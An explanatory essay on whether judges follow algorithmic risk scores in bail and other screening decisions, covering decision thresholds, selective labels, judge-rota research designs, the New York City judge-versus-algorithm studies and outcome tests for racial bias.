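# Do human decision makers follow algorithmic risk predictions in screening decisions, and can their preferences be inferred from their choices?

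## Screening decisions and what a choice reveals about preferences

A screening decision is a yes-or-no choice about a person that depends on predicting an unknown outcome. A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. A hiring manager takes on an applicant without knowing how well the applicant will work or how long they will stay. A loan officer lends to someone who may default. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, also counts medical testing, academic admissions and child welfare investigations as screening decisions.

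Bail is the most studied case. Police in the United States arrest over 10 million people a year (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2017), and more than two-thirds of the people in American jails are legally presumed innocent (*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, 2026). The law also keeps the bail decision unusually narrow. The judge is supposed to consider only what the defendant will do before trial, not guilt or punishment. In New York, during the years Kleinberg and colleagues studied, judges were officially supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, not the risk of a new crime.

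Algorithms now supply many such predictions. A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a person is to have the bad outcome, given as a probability or a grade. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* lists uses in medicine, banking, education and criminal justice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the field and finds that most instruments in criminal courts are simple, old-fashioned statistical formulas applied to a handful of facts, such as age and criminal history. Some systems also turn the score into a recommendation, such as "release" or "detain". A human decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

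A human usually makes the final decision, sometimes because the law requires human involvement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The human also often has information that the algorithm lacks, because a judge has heard the defendant answer questions or a manager has met the applicant. And predicted risk is seldom the only consideration. The child welfare hotline workers studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also had to weigh the agency's resources, any recent investigation of the family and what the caller had just told them. For such reasons, *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes tools that point the human to the most relevant facts of a case instead of recommending an action. Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable,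 because data alone can't determine that.

### The threshold rule

How much risk is too much depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let D be the cost of detaining a defendant who would have come to court, and R the cost of releasing one who fails to appear. These are the judge's error costs. Correct decisions cost nothing, for now. The judge believes that the defendant will fail to appear with probability p. Release is then a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pR. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. A judge who wants the lower expected cost releases when

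pR < (1 − p)D,

which rearranges to

p < D / (D + R).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) derive the same rule for a judge choosing between a "safe" action (jail) and a "risky" one (release).

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a night in jail. It is 0.50 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.10 if a failure to appear is nine times as bad as a needless detention. The assumption that correct decisions have no downside is not strictly true, because jail costs money even when the defendant would have fled, but it can be relaxed. The algebra stays the same if D is how much worse detention is than release for a defendant who would appear, and R is how much worse release is than detention for one who would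 not.

Unlike a probability, a recommendation depends on how someone weighs different kinds of error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that it can be better to train the algorithm to predict probabilities accurately and let the user weigh the errors afterwards. A judge who weighs errors differently from the designer will sometimes override a recommendation even when they agree about the risk.

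The rule also runs backwards. An observer who sees a judge switch from release to detention at risk t can solve for the ratio:

D / R = t / (1 − t).

Economists use the term revealed preference for this kind of reasoning, which infers what people want from what they choose. A court's records are not enough to infer how each judge weighs liberty against missed hearings, because t has to be the risk as the judge perceives it, and the records contain at best the true risk.

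Suppose a judge releases defendants up to a true risk of 0.40 and detains everyone above it. If the judge perceives risk accurately, the implied ratio D:R is 0.40 to 0.60, or 2:3, which means the judge considers a failure to appear one and a half times as bad as a needless detention. If the judge instead underestimates risk and perceives a true 0.40 as 0.25, the same decisions imply a ratio of 0.25 to 0.75, or 1:3, which makes a failure to appear three times as bad. In the table, Judge A perceives risk accurately and has a threshold of 0.40. Judge B perceives half the true odds of failure and has a perceived-risk threshold of 0.25.

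| True risk | Judge A perceives | Judge B perceives | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | release |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | release |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | switching point |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | detain |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | detain |

More cases of this kind would never distinguish the two judges, but the difference between them matters once a court introduces an accurate risk score. If both judges believe the score, Judge A changes nothing. Judge B learns that many defendants are riskier than they seemed, and starts to detain everyone whose risk is between 0.25 and 0.40. A court that had assumed both judges held the ratio 2:3 would not have expected the increase in detentions.

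The problem of inferring preferences from choices predates risk scores and extends well beyond courts. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that proposers value fairness. Manski combined two kinds of preference, selfish and fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs about which offers responders accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish proposers who do so because they expect responders to reject lower offers too often.

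Researchers usually infer preferences from choices by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski calls this assumption "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule, because decision makers have to learn the true probabilities from the same incomplete evidence as the economists who study them. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) reviewed empirical economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs, although the effects of such beliefs are easily mistaken for prejudice. Manski would rather ask people for their probabilities directly. Researchers can also run experiments in which they control the true risk and use the choices to infer how bad people consider each type of error, an approach known as inverse decision theory.

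### Three explanations of an override

Miscalibrated beliefs and private information can also explain choices that seem to reflect unusual preferences. Beliefs are miscalibrated when perceived probabilities differ systematically from the true frequencies. Private information consists of facts available to the human but not to the algorithm or the researcher. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a score of 0.30, the true failure rate among people with the same recorded characteristics. The tool recommends release because the score is below its cut-off of 0.40, but the judge orders detention.

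| Explanation | Judge's threshold | Risk the judge perceives | True risk given all the judge knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different error costs (D:R = 1:4) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | detain |
| Private information | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | detain |
| Miscalibrated beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | detain |

In the top row, the judge accepts the score but minds a missed hearing more than the tool's designers did. In the middle row, the defendant has inadvertently revealed in court that he is about to leave the state, and half of the defendants who are about to leave do not come back. In the bottom row, the judge has learned nothing useful, but the charge sounds alarming and the defendant seems more dangerous than he is. The court record is identical in all three rows, but the right reaction to it differs. Whether the judge in the top row was wrong is a dispute about values. The judge in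 the middle row has used private information to improve on the tool. The judge in the bottom row has miscalibrated beliefs and has made things worse by any standard, including the judge's own.

A pattern across many cases does not by itself reveal a judge's preferences. Suppose that among defendants with a risk score of 0.30, the judge detains 60% of those facing serious charges and 20% of those facing minor ones. The judge may think it worse to release someone accused of a serious crime who then absconds. Hearings on serious charges may bring out more relevant facts. Or the judge may wrongly believe that defendants facing serious charges are more likely to flee. The percentages are consistent with all three explanations. Rambachan proves more generally that if every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's error costs, and the data leave room for useful private information, then some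 set of preferences will justify whatever the judge did. To learn more, researchers need an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that certain characteristics change the judge's beliefs about risk but not the error costs. With that assumption and some limits on the unobserved outcomes, they can test whether any preferences fit the choices.

A decision maker who seems to weigh errors unusually may instead be concerned about a different outcome from the one being predicted. A New York judge, for example, may privately worry about violence as well as missed hearings, and a score for missed hearings does not account for violence. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and chose to study bail partly because the problem is limited there. In sentencing, retribution, deterrence and remorse also matter, so a better forecast of reoffending would not show that the judge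 had decided badly.

The other complication is that some of what the algorithm doesn't observe may be noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish case-specific facts, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Both are missing from the data and can change the decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask whether overrides add valuable private information or bring back human biases and mistakes. They can't tell from the frequency of overrides alone, because either could lead to an override, so they need to know what happened afterwards.

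### The outcomes that nobody sees

A defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing, so the records never show whether that person would have skipped one if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which researchers see the outcome (the "label") only for people who received one of the two decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* notes that these people are not a random sample, because the decision makers under study picked them.

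An example with ten invented defendants illustrates the problem. Five have a risk score of 0.20 and five have a score of 0.60. The judge releases six. The last two columns of the table show two possible scenarios for what each defendant would do if released.

| Defendant | Score | Decision | Court record | Possible truth 1 | Possible truth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | release | appeared | appears | appears |
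| 2 | 0.20 | release | appeared | appears | appears |
| 3 | 0.20 | release | appeared | appears | appears |
| 4 | 0.20 | release | failed | fails | fails |
| 5 | 0.20 | detain | unknown | fails | appears |
| 6 | 0.60 | release | appeared | appears | appears |
| 7 | 0.60 | release | failed | fails | fails |
| 8 | 0.60 | detain | unknown | fails | appears |
| 9 | 0.60 | detain | unknown | fails | appears |
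| 10 | 0.60 | detain | unknown | fails | appears |

Two of the six released defendants failed to appear. The court record doesn't show whether the four detained defendants would have appeared, so the failure rate for all ten could be anything from 20% to 60%. If all four would have failed to appear, the judge was right to detain them and showed particularly good judgment about defendant 5, whom the tool would have released. The score also ranks people well in this case, since 40% of the low scorers and 80% of the high scorers fail. If all four would have appeared, their detentions were needless and the score is worthless, because the failure rate is 20% in both groups.

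A common way to fill in the missing outcomes is to give each detained defendant the failure rate of released defendants with the same score. Here defendant 5 would count as a quarter of a failure and defendants 8 to 10 as half a failure each, for a total of 3.75 failures among the ten. This method assumes that the judge had no useful information beyond the score. If the judge released defendants 6 and 7 because their manner was reassuring, and it did indicate lower risk, then their failure rate is a poor estimate for the three high scorers who stayed in jail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another method, which counts a case as a bad outcome when several decision makers consistently reject such cases. If those decision makers share an error, the method treats it as a true outcome. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*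 states that all such methods rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem of missing outcomes pervasive in decisions that screen people in or out. Banks, for example, do not learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and firms do not learn how rejected candidates would have performed. Kleinberg and colleagues exploit the fact that the problem is one-sided. When a judge released someone, the record shows whether that person failed to appear, so it is easy to work out what jail would have prevented. Researchers have to guess only what would have happened if people the judge jailed had been released.

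### What a rota makes possible

The best remedy outside an experiment is to use the way courts assign cases. In many courts, a defendant's judge depends on who is sitting that day. This is called quasi-random assignment, where a rota or similar process gives each decision maker a comparable mix of cases. Judges still release very different shares of defendants, so researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to observe outcomes for the kinds of defendants that stricter judges would detain.

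Suppose that a lenient and a strict judge each hear 100 cases from the same pool. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 fail to appear. Based on the strict judge's records alone, anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 30 detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. The lenient judge's records narrow this range. If all 100 of the lenient judge's defendants were released, between 18 and 28 would fail to appear, depending on how many of the 10 detained defendants would do so. Because the rota makes the two groups of cases alike, the same limits apply to the strict judge's defendants. Ten of those failures are already on the strict judge's record, so between 8 and 18 of the 30 detained defendants would have failed to appear, a rate between 27% and 60%. With real samples, there is also chance variation to allow for.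 Rambachan uses bounds of this form, which do not require the judges to share preferences or to be equally good at assessing defendants.

We can get a more precise estimate by also assuming that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, plus 20 more. Those 20 then account for the 8 additional failures, so their failure rate is 40%. They are the defendants on whom the two judges disagree, which makes their cases the most informative about where each judge's threshold lies. The assumption is strong, and it fails if the strict judge is lenient towards some group that the lenient judge is not.

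All of this depends on the rota assigning cases to judges as if at random, which can be partly checked. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) compared cases only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. It measured each judge's leniency by the release rate in that judge's other cases, then checked whether defendants' characteristics predicted the leniency of the judge they were assigned. The rota limits what the true risks can be but leaves open how a judge perceives them, so it can't reveal preferences by itself.

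### Responding, obeying and deciding better

If a court gives its judges a risk score, people who ask whether it "works" may be asking whether judges respond to it, whether they follow it, or whether they decide better with it. These questions can have different answers.

Judges respond to a risk score if having it changes their decisions, and measuring this requires a comparison with similar cases decided without the score. Whether judges obey the score, meaning that their decisions match its recommendations, can be measured with a simple count. This is perhaps why agreement rates are so popular, but they can mislead badly. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants, and a judge who never looks at it also releases 80, for unrelated reasons. The judge and the tool will agree in about 68 cases, even though the judge has not responded to it at all. Conversely, a judge who detained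 half of the highest-risk defendants before the tool was introduced and 70% afterwards has responded strongly, but still overrides three in ten "detain" recommendations. Agreement is also different from trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a call worker may think the score is an excellent measure of risk and still set it aside because risk was not what mattered in that case.

A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it. McLaughlin and Spiess model a judge who faces an extra personal penalty, P, such as an audit or bad press, for releasing someone against the tool's advice if that person then fails to appear. When the tool recommends detention, the judge's threshold for detaining falls from D/(D + R) to D/(D + R + P). With D = 2, R = 3 and P = 3, it falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so a judge who privately believes the risk is 0.30 now detains. Agreement with the tool rises,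 but the judge's private information is wasted, so in their model this kind of deference makes decisions worse.

Whether algorithmic predictions improve people's decisions is the hardest thing to establish. An accurate tool may still predict no better than the judge, and even a better one has little effect if judges disregard it. Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, simulate a perfectly rational user and find that a single wrong prior belief can be enough to make outcomes worse with a prediction than without one. For example, suppose a doctor reads that a patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who had little treatment, the forecast is a reason to treat aggressively, but if they had the heaviest treatment available, it is a reason to stop. A doctor who is wrong about how those patients were treated can make the wrong choice even when the forecast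 is correct. To test whether an algorithm improves decisions, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the human alone, the algorithm alone and the human with the algorithm, using cases in which chance decides whether the human sees the recommendation.

Even a clean comparison can't show whether the score improved decisions unless we know how much weight to give each kind of error. Suppose that with the score, a court needlessly detains six fewer people but releases three more who fail to appear. This avoids 6D of harm and adds 3R. If D:R is 2:3, the score avoids 12 units of harm and adds 9, so it helps. If the ratio is 1:3, it avoids 6 and adds 9, so it does harm overall. These are the ratios of Judge A and Judge B, who made identical decisions before the score was introduced.

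## New York City judges compared with an algorithm they never saw

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who used records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. A judge had to decide about pretrial release in 758,027 of these cases. The researchers built their algorithm after the judges had made these decisions, so the study can't show how judges respond to a risk score. It tests whether a different choice of whom to jail would have led to fewer missed hearings or fewer people in jail.

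The judges released about 74% of defendants. Of those, 15% failed to appear and 26% were rearrested before their case ended. The study treats each decision as release or jail, but New York judges often set bail, so some of the defendants it counts as detained were in jail because they could not pay. It also uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, so its much-quoted crime reductions in New York are reductions in missed court dates.

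The algorithm consists of many small decision trees, built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on released defendants, because only they had known outcomes, and tested it on cases held out of training. Its inputs were the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race or gender. Given one released defendant who failed to appear and one who came to court, it assigned the higher risk to the one who failed to appear about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools scored between 64% and 73% on this measure, so the New York algorithm was not unusually good at ranking defendants by risk.

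Even so, some of the judges' decisions were puzzling. They released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, although they jailed about 26% of all defendants and would have jailed this whole group if they had gone strictly by predicted risk. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and police rearrested 62.7%. Private information is a poor defence of these releases as a group, because if the judges had seen something in court that made these defendants safe to release, most of them should have come back.

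### Starting from the lenient judges

If the algorithm chose whom to release, it would choose some defendants whom the judges jailed, so we couldn't count all the failures that its choices would lead to. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this selective labels problem by starting with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and using the algorithm only to choose which of them to jail.

The earlier example of a lenient and a strict judge, each with 100 comparable cases, illustrates the procedure. It ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and detains them one at a time, starting with the riskiest. Suppose the first 11 include 8 who failed to appear, and the next 9 include 4 more.

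| Who decides | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 10 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm detains 11 | 79 | 10 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm detains 20 | 70 | 6 |

With 11 extra detentions, the algorithm has as many failures as the strict judge but jails nine fewer people. With 20, it matches the strict judge's release rate and has four fewer failures. Neither comparison requires guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

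The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency, comparing judges who heard cases in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week. The strictest fifth jailed 22.3 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 30.7% fewer failures to appear. Jailing more of the most lenient judges' defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 11.2 points, or a 49.8% reduction with the full 22.3 points. Across all the stricter groups, following the algorithm would have matched the judges' reduction in failures with 48.2% as many extra detentions, or produced a reduction 75.8% larger with the same number. The stricter judges took their extra detainees from across the range of predicted risk, including people with fairly low predicted risk, rather than just adding the next riskiest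 defendants.

The method relies on the rota to give lenient and strict judges similar defendants. It also assumes that the two groups of judges have similar private information and use it about equally well. The second assumption matters because the algorithm starts with a group from which lenient judges have already removed some defendants, partly on the basis of what they saw in court. If lenient judges are better than strict ones at reading defendants, their skill will make the algorithm look better than it is.

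Kleinberg and colleagues could check only indirectly whether judges used private information. Suppose judges release a risky-looking defendant only when something in court reassures them. A lenient judge releases more of these defendants, including less reassuring ones, so the lenient judge's released defendants should fail more often than a strict judge's at the same predicted risk. The researchers found that the relationship between predicted and actual failure rates was much the same for both. This is evidence against a large role for private information in marginal release decisions, but we can infer little from it about the defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed.

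### A rule for the whole city

The main results come from a broader simulation, which ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases them in that order, including people whom every judge might have jailed. If the city kept its jailing rate the same, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%, from about 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. If it kept the number of failures the same, it could jail 41.9% fewer people, or about 15% of defendants instead of 26%. A similar simulation of felony defendants from 40 large urban counties across the United States gave smaller reductions, of about 19% and 25% respectively.

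This simulation fills in the missing outcomes with the failure rates of similar released defendants, so it understates the risk of defendants whom the judges jailed for good reasons that the records omit. If the rule newly releases ten of every 100 defendants, and their true failure rate is 28 percentage points higher than estimated, the estimated reduction of 2.8 failures per 100 defendants disappears. The contraction of the lenient judges' caseload is therefore stronger evidence that the judges misranked defendants, and the citywide numbers are better read as estimates of what a reform might achieve.

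Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that researchers can sometimes conclude quite a lot without filling in the missing outcomes. Suppose that judges release 90% of a certain type of defendant, and 80% of those come to court. Then at least 72% of all defendants of that type would come to court if released, even if every jailed one would have fled. An algorithm that recommends detention for all of them is therefore wrong more often than right, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to two groups, such as two races, and also ask whether the algorithm makes each decision at similar rates for both. When the data show that an existing algorithm can't be among the best available, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, for every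 possible set of missing outcomes.

Their guarantee counts both kinds of mistake equally (D = R), so a court that considers needless detention worse than a missed hearing might reject the replacement. It also applies to rules that use only recorded characteristics, so it isn't enough to evaluate a judge who has also heard the defendant speak. This is one reason Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the research comparing humans with algorithms mixed and hard to interpret. Laboratory experiments can give the human and the algorithm the same prediction task, but they leave out much of what a judge learns in court. Court records come from real hearings, but they don't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

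### Goals the algorithm leaves out

Omitted payoff bias could also make the judges look worse than they were. If a judge jails a defendant who seems violent but would reliably come to court, the comparison counts that decision as a mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked outcomes their rule had not been designed to predict. Ranking defendants by the risk of a missed hearing also reduced rearrests, including arrests for violent crimes. They then trained algorithms on other outcomes, including violent crime, and again found possible reductions in every category. So a concern about violence doesn't explain why the judges did worse than the algorithm. Defendants who are likely to miss court are also, on average, more likely to be rearrested, and a judge who cared about either would have wanted to jail more of the riskiest group.

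About 89% of the people whom the judges jailed were Black or Hispanic. The unconstrained algorithm raised this share slightly, to 90%, even though it had no access to race. A judge who was trying to hold the share down might object to that, so the researchers added limits on the racial composition of the jail population. When they required the algorithm to match the judges' shares of Black and Hispanic detainees, failures to appear still fell by 24.6%. Under a stricter limit, which reduced the combined share to about 80%, they fell by 22.7%. Avoiding disparity can't explain much of the gap between the judges and the algorithm either, because it was possible to reduce both disparity and failures to appear.

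These tests work only for goals that can be measured from the records. A judge may be reluctant to jail someone who cares for a sick parent or would lose their job, but the algorithm's data include neither fact. The judge might accept more missed hearings to keep such defendants out of jail, and the simulation would count each extra one as an error.

### An algorithm that imitates the judges

If judges have useful private information, their decisions should be better than those of any algorithm that imitates them without it. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the same recorded characteristics as before, without data on who failed to appear. They then simulated jailing defendants, starting with those the algorithm predicted a judge would be most likely to jail.

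The model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did. It copied their general habits, including any mistaken ones, but it treated defendants with the same recorded characteristics alike. The judges sometimes departed from these habits, and this made outcomes worse overall. Some departures may have reflected valuable information, but the harm from mood, fatigue, misleading impressions and other sources of inconsistency outweighed any benefit. The judges' decisions were also harder to predict for high-risk defendants, for whom mistakes about release lead to the most missed hearings.

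Part of this inconsistency may come from differences between judges, because the model imitating them was trained on all their decisions together. If one judge is always strict with young defendants and another is always lenient, their combined decisions look erratic even though each judge is consistent. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In these cases, 21 magistrates decided whether to require a secured bond or grant a personal bond, which lets a defendant go home without paying first.

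The researchers looked for every small decision tree that matched a magistrate's decisions about as well as the best tree did. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, simple rules based on a few questions about age, earlier warrants and the type of crime accounted for at least 85% of decisions. This result is less impressive because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would have been right about as often. The researchers had also set aside the cases that none of the good trees could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions.

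Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of these leftover cases. Every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county that the dataset omitted, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the dataset didn't contain. So some departures from a judge's usual rule rest on private information. The Texas study did not examine what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether this information led to better decisions. In New York, where the outcomes were available, the departures did more harm than good.

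The judges were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. In similar cases, a single judge reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different judges agreed only about 55% of the time. The researchers estimate that the judges labelled 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. Some of what looks like noise in a citywide average could therefore come from judges consistently following different rules. Even so, a defendant's outcome would still depend on which judge was sitting, which the defendant cannot control.

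### Why the error costs stay hidden

Kleinberg and colleagues don't need to know how the judges weigh the two mistakes to conclude that the judges could have done better. Fewer missed hearings with the same number of people in jail is an improvement whether D:R is 2:3 or 1:3. This is a great strength of the comparison, but because the conclusion doesn't depend on the judges' weights, the comparison reveals little about their preferences.

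Judges' preferences are hard to infer from their decisions. A judge who knowingly releases defendants with a failure rate of 56.3% must have a threshold at least that high, so D/R is at least 0.563/0.437, or about 1.3. If the same judge also knowingly jails a defendant whose risk is 10%, the threshold is at most 10% and D/R is at most one-ninth. No single ratio fits both decisions, so either the judge misperceives the risks or the error costs differ from one defendant to another. A report by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) gives the example of a judge who is more lenient towards younger defendants or those with unusual family circumstances.

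The comparison treats such differences as mistakes because it assumes that a needless detention is equally bad for every defendant and that judges share this view. Under that assumption, judges may disagree about how many people to jail, but not about which defendants deserve more leniency at a given level of risk. The disagreement over young defendants in Texas casts doubt on the assumption, although it could also come from different beliefs about how risky young people are.

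A judge may release a defendant for reasons other than leniency. In Texas, magistrates seemed willing to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold. Manchanda and colleagues concluded from the paperwork that the magistrates expected the immigration authorities to deal with these defendants. It would therefore be a mistake to read these decisions as a sign that the magistrates cared little about missed hearings. Researchers need an exclusion restriction to learn about an individual judge's preferences, and Rambachan uses one to test New York's judges one at a time.

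## Whether bail judges hold Black and white defendants to different standards

A judge may weigh the same error differently depending on the defendant's race. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) reports that New York City judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants between 2008 and 2013. A gap like this could arise because judges mind needless detention less when the defendant is Black, or because they apply the same risk threshold to two groups with different risks.

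The economist Gary Becker proposed a way to tell these apart, now known as the outcome test. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, describe his example of a mortgage lender. If the lender's loans to Black applicants are more profitable than its loans to white applicants, it may be turning away Black applicants whom it would have accepted if they were white. Becker's idea was to look for the profit that such a lender gives up.

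The equivalent test for bail looks at marginal defendants, the ones a judge only just decided to release. If a judge applies one threshold to everybody, marginal defendants of both races should fail equally often. If the marginal white defendants fail more often, the judge was willing to take a bigger risk on them. The failure rate at the margin is the threshold t from the threshold rule, so it also gives the ratio of error costs if the judge perceives risk accurately.

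### Why averages mislead

Court records don't show which defendants were marginal. Comparing everyone the judge released instead can be misleading, as an invented example with 100 defendants of each race shows.

| True risk | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose one judge releases every defendant with a risk of up to 0.40. Another uses that cutoff for white defendants but a cutoff of 0.30 for Black defendants.

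| | Released (white, Black) | Average failure rate (white, Black) | Failure rate at the margin (white, Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90, 80 | 18%, 25% | 40%, 40% |
| Stricter with Black defendants | 90, 60 | 18%, 20% | 40%, 30% |

The first judge treats the two groups alike and the second is harder on Black defendants. But the averages make both judges seem to favour Black defendants, because the Black defendants they release fail more often. The averages are misleading because they include many people who were never close to the threshold, and one group has more very safe people than the other. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) note in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that it also affects tests for bias in lending, hiring and policing.

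### Marginal defendants in Miami and Philadelphia

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used the rota to work out the failure rate of marginal defendants, those on whom judges disagreed, separately for each race. They followed the same method as in the earlier example of a lenient and a strict judge, but applied it across many judges. They had 162,836 cases from Philadelphia, where seven full-time bail judges worked in shifts, and 93,417 weekend cases from Miami-Dade County, where 170 trial judges took turns setting bail. Their main outcome was rearrest before the case ended, because the Miami data did not include missed hearings.

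Police rearrested about 23.6% of marginal white defendants and 1.4% of marginal Black defendants. The gap of 22.2 percentage points is very large but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points. The gap was 23.1 points under a second method, which gave each judge equal weight. Comparing averages would have shown a gap in the opposite direction, because police rearrested released Black defendants 1.9 points more often than released white defendants.

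Most of the evidence comes from Miami. In an online appendix, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) report a gap of 26 points in Miami and 4.5 points in Philadelphia, where the standard error is 18 points. With only seven Philadelphia judges, it is hard to know whether they were unbiased or quite badly biased.

The method also makes the strong assumption from the earlier example, that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would. The assumption has to hold only within each race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tested it on the New York data and decisively rejected it, which is a reason to be careful with the Miami numbers. Biased policing would make the method understate the judges' bias. If police are quicker to rearrest Black people for the same behaviour, the marginal Black defendants behaved better than their rearrest rate suggests.

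### Dislike or mistaken belief

Suppose that one judge perceives risk accurately but has a threshold of 0.40 for white defendants and 0.30 for Black defendants. A second judge has a threshold of 0.40 for everyone but overestimates the risk of every Black defendant by 0.10. Both judges release Black defendants up to a true risk of 0.30, so they make the same decisions in every case and get the same result on the outcome test. In symbols, a judge who adds an error b to the true risk p releases when

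p + b ≤ t,

which is the same rule as

p ≤ t − b.

The judges behind these decisions weigh errors differently. The first judge's D:R ratio is 2:3 for white defendants and 3:7 for Black defendants, so this judge gives less weight to needlessly detaining a Black defendant. The second judge's ratio is 2:3 for both groups.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows that a failed test rules out accurate statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as evidence about risk, gets the risk right on average and applies the same threshold to everyone. But the test generally can't distinguish a preference for treating one race more harshly from a mistaken belief about risk, a point that Bohren and colleagues also make about discrimination in general. In Hull's example, a judge interprets each defendant's demeanour and record correctly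 but starts with the wrong idea of how risky the average Black defendant is. This judge can make the same decisions as one with accurate beliefs and a lower threshold for Black defendants. An exclusion restriction can allow for both possibilities by letting error costs vary with race but not with certain other characteristics.

If a judge accurately ranks defendants of each race by risk, each additional defendant released should be riskier than the last, whatever the threshold. Hull shows that a departure from this pattern can rule out taste alone as the explanation, meaning accurate beliefs combined with different thresholds for Black and white defendants.

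If judges disliked Black defendants but could rank them by risk, they would release the safest first, and the marginal defendants would be the riskiest of those released. The Miami and Philadelphia results do not seem to fit this pattern. Marginal Black defendants had a rearrest rate of 1.4%, compared with about 19% for all released Black defendants. Taken literally, the estimates also imply very strange preferences. Judges would consider a rearrest about three times as bad as a needless detention for white defendants (a threshold of 0.236), but about 70 times as bad for Black defendants (a threshold of 0.014). The 1.4% estimate is too uncertain to support such an exact ratio, but mistaken beliefs are a more natural explanation than a twentyfold difference in how much judges value people's liberty.

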